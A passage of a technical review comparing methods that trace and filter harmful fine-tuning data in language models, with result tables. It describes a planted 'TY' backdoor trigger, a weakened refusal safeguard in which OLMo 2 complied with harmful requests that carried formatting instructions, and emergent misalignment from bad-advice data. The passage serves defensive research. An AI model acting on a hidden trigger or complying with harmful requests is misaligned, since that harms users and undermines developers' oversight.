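Example A has a large gradient on a parameter that the rest of the data tightly constrains, so removing A changes little. The inverse Hessian plays much the same role as the inverse covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance, and it is just as hard to compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it, usually with EK-FAC for language models. Jiao and colleagues found that methods without a Hessian ran much faster than those that approximate one.

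The theory also assumes conditions that language models rarely meet. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that developers seldom train a model until its loss reaches a minimum, and that the loss may curve downwards in some directions. They tested three approximations on small models trained from scratch. For each of several grammatical patterns and facts, they trained one model with the relevant sentences and another without them, and kept the cases that only the first model got right. They then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. In screening, some flagged examples will therefore look innocent to a human reviewer, who can't easily tell whether they are indirect causes or were flagged by mistake.

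*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) avoids computing gradients for every new query. It trains an embedding model specifically for attribution, because ordinary embeddings were not designed for it. The resulting embeddings are about as easy to search as any others, but the encoder has to be trained first.

### Joining a hidden state to a gradient

RepT, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, combines the two kinds of information. It describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model:

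$$v(z)=\big[\,h_{\text{last prompt token}}\;;\;\nabla_{h}\,\ell_{\text{first response token}}\,\big]$$

The score represents each example as two vectors joined together. The first is the hidden state just before the response begins. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which indicates how that state would have to change to produce the training answer. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of a training example and a harmful reference example.

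The test mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones from Alpaca, and used held-out harmful examples from the same source as the unsafe reference. These are the AUPRCs:

| Score (unsafe reference) | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

RepT was also fast, because it works with hidden states, which have thousands of entries, rather than with a model's billions of parameters. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours, LESS took 0.56 hours and influence functions took about 20 hours. With all the weights trained, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

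All six baselines use gradients, so the results don't show how much of RepT's near-perfect score plain embedding similarity, a much simpler method, would have achieved. It would probably have achieved a lot of it, because every planted example starts with a harmful request and the ordinary examples come from Alpaca, so the subject of the prompt is nearly enough to tell them apart. In a similar test by Jiao and colleagues, Rep-Sim had an average AUPRC of 0.989 on Llama-3.1-8B. An ablation found that each half of the RepT vector helped and that the two together did best, but it used the same easy data as the baseline comparison.

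Refusal examples would be a better test. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request have vectors with identical first halves, because the hidden state is taken before the response begins. The vectors can differ only in the gradient at the first response token, where "I'm sorry" and "Sure" diverge. The gradient could separate the two very well, unless the hidden-state half has such a larger norm that it dominates the cosine.

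The paper's backdoor experiment is stronger evidence that RepT adds something. The planted examples were ordinary Alpaca prompts with "TY" added at the front and the sentiment of the response altered. LESS had an AUPRC of 0.113 at best, against a base rate of 0.05, while RepT scored 1.000 on all three models. Two letters barely change what a prompt means, and an outside embedding model would not have been trained to give them any special weight. The fine-tuned model had learned to respond differently when they were present, so its hidden state just before the response probably recorded whether they were there.

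### Probes and persona vectors

The unplanted behaviour Goodfire traced in OLMo 2 7B depends on how the user words a harmful request. Before preference training, the model refused such requests with or without a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Afterwards, it often complied when the request included such an instruction, though it still refused otherwise. Ai2 (2026), which develops the OLMo models, says more generally that training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in a particular context.

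Goodfire calls its method a probe, although it is a difference between averages and not a trained classifier:

1. Collect 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference training and answered afterwards.
2. For each request, subtract the average hidden state of the refusal from that of the harmful answer. Average these differences to get a direction b.
3. For each training pair, subtract the average hidden state of the rejected response from that of the preferred one.
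4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between that difference and b.

All the hidden states come from the model as it was before preference training.

The subtraction in step 3 fixes the problem that made distance scores fail on reversed preference labels. It cancels out the subject the two responses share, so reversing a pair's label reverses the sign of its score. The ranking supports this. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the reverse was true. Many of the requests in the two groups were similar, so no score based on the prompts alone could have separated the groups.

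Goodfire removed the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and retrained the model, which reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. A version of LESS and a language model that compared the toxicity of the two responses were less effective at that scale, although both did better than the probe when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs instead reduced the behaviour by 78%, with a small loss of mathematical ability. Filtering by source reduced it most, by 84%, when Goodfire removed everything written by four of the 20 language models that had generated the responses.

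Ranking all 378,000 pairs with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language-model judge, but the $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 requests needed to build the probe. Goodfire started with 8,000 candidates and generated 100 responses to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from two versions of the model. Another language model then had to grade all of these responses, about 3.2 million in total. If grading one cost as much as judging one response in the training data, grading them all would have cost roughly $2,100. A developer could surely manage with fewer responses.

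A persona vector is a similar direction for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but its method can in principle extract a direction for any trait from a definition of it, so the developer doesn't have to find a reference set first.

*Concept Influence* shows how such directions relate to influence functions. An influence function starts from the gradient of the loss on a reference answer. Concept Influence replaces this with the gradient of the model's activation along a direction v, such as the one for evil, so that the ranking depends less on the wording of any one answer. Leaving out the Hessian and several other terms gives two much cheaper scores:

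$$\text{projection difference}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],\qquad \text{vector filter}=v\cdot a(x,y)$$

Here a(x, y) is the hidden state for the training prompt and response, and y′ is the model's own response to the same prompt.

The projection difference accounts for what the model already does. Suppose one training response scores 5 along the evil direction, and the model's own response would also score 5. Another training response scores 3, and the model's own response would score −1. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. Ranking the second higher makes more sense because training on the first would teach the model little.

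On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142, and the Concept Influence method took 1,170, about as long as ordinary influence functions. *Concept Influence* tested these methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The Concept Influence method changed the retrained model's evil score the most on all four, and the two faster methods matched ordinary influence functions in many cases. Half the examples in each dataset were bad, which makes this task much easier than finding 100 bad examples in 10,000.

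### Ranking examples that are all harmful

Moderation classifiers score an example's content, not its effect on the model being trained. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by removing differences in category.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it misaligned in about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions. WildGuard labelled every example unsafe, so its verdicts were useless for ranking them. But it also assigns each verdict a probability, and Paulo and colleagues found that the logarithms of these probabilities made a strong baseline. They removed 20% of the examples by each ranking and retrained the model 12 times per filter:

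| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

The influence scores therefore contain information about damage that WildGuard's do not. They were computed from the model's own answers to the test questions, with misaligned and well-behaved answers counting in opposite directions. As in LARF and the Goodfire probe, this contrast cancels whatever the two kinds of answer share, such as being in English or giving advice. Cosine similarity between gradients did nearly as well as EK-FAC and was much faster.

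WildGuard did better at predicting how much damage examples would do by themselves. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into tenths by score and trained a model on each tenth. Models trained on the tenths that WildGuard ranked as more harmful tended to be more misaligned, although the trend was mostly weaker than with influence scores. The influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them. Scores from other model families transferred only partly, as one would expect if the damage depends partly on the model.

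Any decent classifier can identify a dataset made entirely of bad advice, and a developer who finds one should delete it. The experiment's practical value therefore comes from its second dataset, an even mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

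### A better ranking doesn't always give a safer model

SAFT provides an even clearer case. Its score had an AUROC below 0.7, but filtering with it had a large effect. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on their mixtures and measured the share of harmful responses. When 25% of the training data was harmful, the share was 39.9% without filtering, 37.9% after removing examples at random, and 28.8% after removing the same number with SAFT.

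Choi and colleagues also tested a perfect filter, which removed every example labelled harmful from a dataset that was 30% harmful. The resulting model gave harmful responses 32.0% of the time, compared with 29.6% after SAFT. By the precision and recall above, SAFT had left about 370 harmful examples in the data and removed about 450 safe ones. They suggest that some of the examples labelled safe were damaging and that SAFT removed them. The 2.4-point gap may also be partly noise, since SAFT's results varied by about a point between runs.

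The gains from LARF are smaller. Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 highest-ranked examples from sets of 10,000 on programming, medicine and mathematics, then retrained three models on each. Attack success was 0 to 6 percentage points lower than with random removal. The test seems to have used 400 prompts. With that many, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The biggest improvements were mostly on the programming data. Li and colleagues say that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

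These results fit the earlier retraining tests. Removing the examples that Rep-Sim picked with nearly perfect accuracy sometimes made a model worse, and filtering by Ada3 moved the gender gap in opposite directions in two models.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared several detectors on the same planted data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, removed the 6,000 that each method ranked highest, and retrained the model:

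| Ranking | Bad examples removed | Bad share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 32% | 6.14% |
| Trained probe | 76% | 24% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 3% | 0.00% |

The activation-shift score compares how training changed the model's hidden states on each document with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The probe is a linear classifier trained on synthetic examples of good and bad answers. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each document against a written description of the behaviour.

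Here the best detectors did produce the safest models, but EK-FAC was an exception. It removed more bad examples than the activation-shift score but left the model twice as misaligned, and with 800 answers per model, its result can't be distinguished from that of random removal. This is hard to reconcile with the bad-advice study, where the examples EK-FAC chose mattered more than its accuracy suggested. One possible reason is that Paulo and colleagues' query contrasted good and bad answers, whereas Rosser and Lee describe only a set of target queries.

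The number of bad examples left behind doesn't reliably predict misalignment either. In the bad-advice study, a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, made the model as misaligned as the full set did. After the judge's filtering, 163 bad examples remained among 5,837 ordinary chats, and the model gave no misaligned answers. The surrounding good data probably helps, so a filter needs much higher recall on a mostly bad dataset than on a mostly good one.

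### Behaviours that survive every filter

Rosser and Lee then applied the same four detectors to behaviours that nobody had planted. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples from the model's public training data. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during this stage, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, a liberal lean and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour and detector, they removed the detector's top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model.

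Filtering mostly did no better than random removal, as mentioned earlier, and refusal was the main exception. The trained probe's filter for mentions of ethical frameworks also looked successful, but the retrained model had hardly become an assistant at all and scored low on every other behaviour too. A developer who measured only the target behaviour would have thought the filter worked.

Poor detection can't explain all of this. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers, which are easy to find, from all the training documents, but the retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before.

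A better explanation is that the fine-tuning data didn't teach most of these behaviours. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, all seven behaviours except refusal still increased, although bold formatting and validating users' feelings increased less. The starting model had already been trained on instruction-following data. Rosser and Lee suggest that it learned the character of a chat assistant from that data, and that almost any chat data brings out the whole character, including its habit of seeing both sides. In that case no subset of the fine-tuning data is responsible for these behaviours, so even a perfect attribution method could not find one.

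This doesn't explain everything. According to one test, fine-tuning did teach the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, yet filtering failed to remove the habit. Filtering worked somewhat better on this behaviour when fine-tuning started from an earlier version of the model, without the intermediate training. Each evaluation used 100 questions, so small effects could also have gone unnoticed.

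Filtering cut Goodfire's behaviour by 63% even though it was natural, so whether a behaviour was planted doesn't fully explain whether filtering works. Planting does make the task easier, because it puts the whole cause into one group of examples that differ visibly from the rest. But filtering probably worked in Goodfire's case mainly because preference training had introduced the behaviour. OLMo 2 refused those requests before that stage and complied afterwards, so the change must have come from there, and the data contained many pairs that directly rewarded compliance. Goodfire's behaviour is also a change in when the model refuses, and refusal is the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter. They also tested the reverse, and adding the top-ranked refusal documents to the coding data brought refusals back.

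This is encouraging for safety screening, since refusals are often what a developer most wants to protect. It also suggests a check to run before using any attribution method. A developer can train the model on a slice of data unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as coding problems. If the behaviour appears anyway, ranking the rest of the data is unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to look at earlier stages of training or a different remedy. The check takes only one training run, whereas Rosser and Lee spent most of their time and money on retraining, not scoring.

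### Inputs, costs and known failures

The costs below come from different models, datasets and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | Clean or unsafe reference | Minutes for 10,000 examples | Follows subject; confuses refusals with harmful answers |
| SAFT | The training set and about 100 labelled examples | One forward pass per example | Unlikely to work when harm is rare |
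| LARF | Harmful requests with both harmful answers and refusals | 0.5 hours on one processor for Alpaca | Favours long lists; small gains after removal |
| LESS | Unsafe reference, gradients | 0.56 hours with LoRA, 140 with all weights | Refusals lower its accuracy; poor at finding backdoors |
| Influence functions | Reference answers, gradients, approximate Hessian | About 20 hours in the same test | Top examples may lack the property in question |
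| RepT | Unsafe reference, hidden states and their gradients | 0.37 hours with LoRA, 0.43 with all weights | Untested against refusals or plain embeddings |
| Goodfire's probe | Good and bad answers to the same prompts | $30 for 378,000 pairs, plus building the probe | Weaker than rivals when removing few examples |
| Vector filter | A direction for the trait | 57 seconds for 1,000 examples | Ignores what the model already does |
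| Concept Influence | A direction for the trait, gradients, approximate Hessian | 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples | As slow as influence functions |
| Moderation classifier | Nothing beyond the text | One forward pass through the classifier | Misses damaging examples with harmless content |
| Language-model judge | A written description of the behaviour | $500 for 378,000 pairs | No better than random on most natural behaviours |
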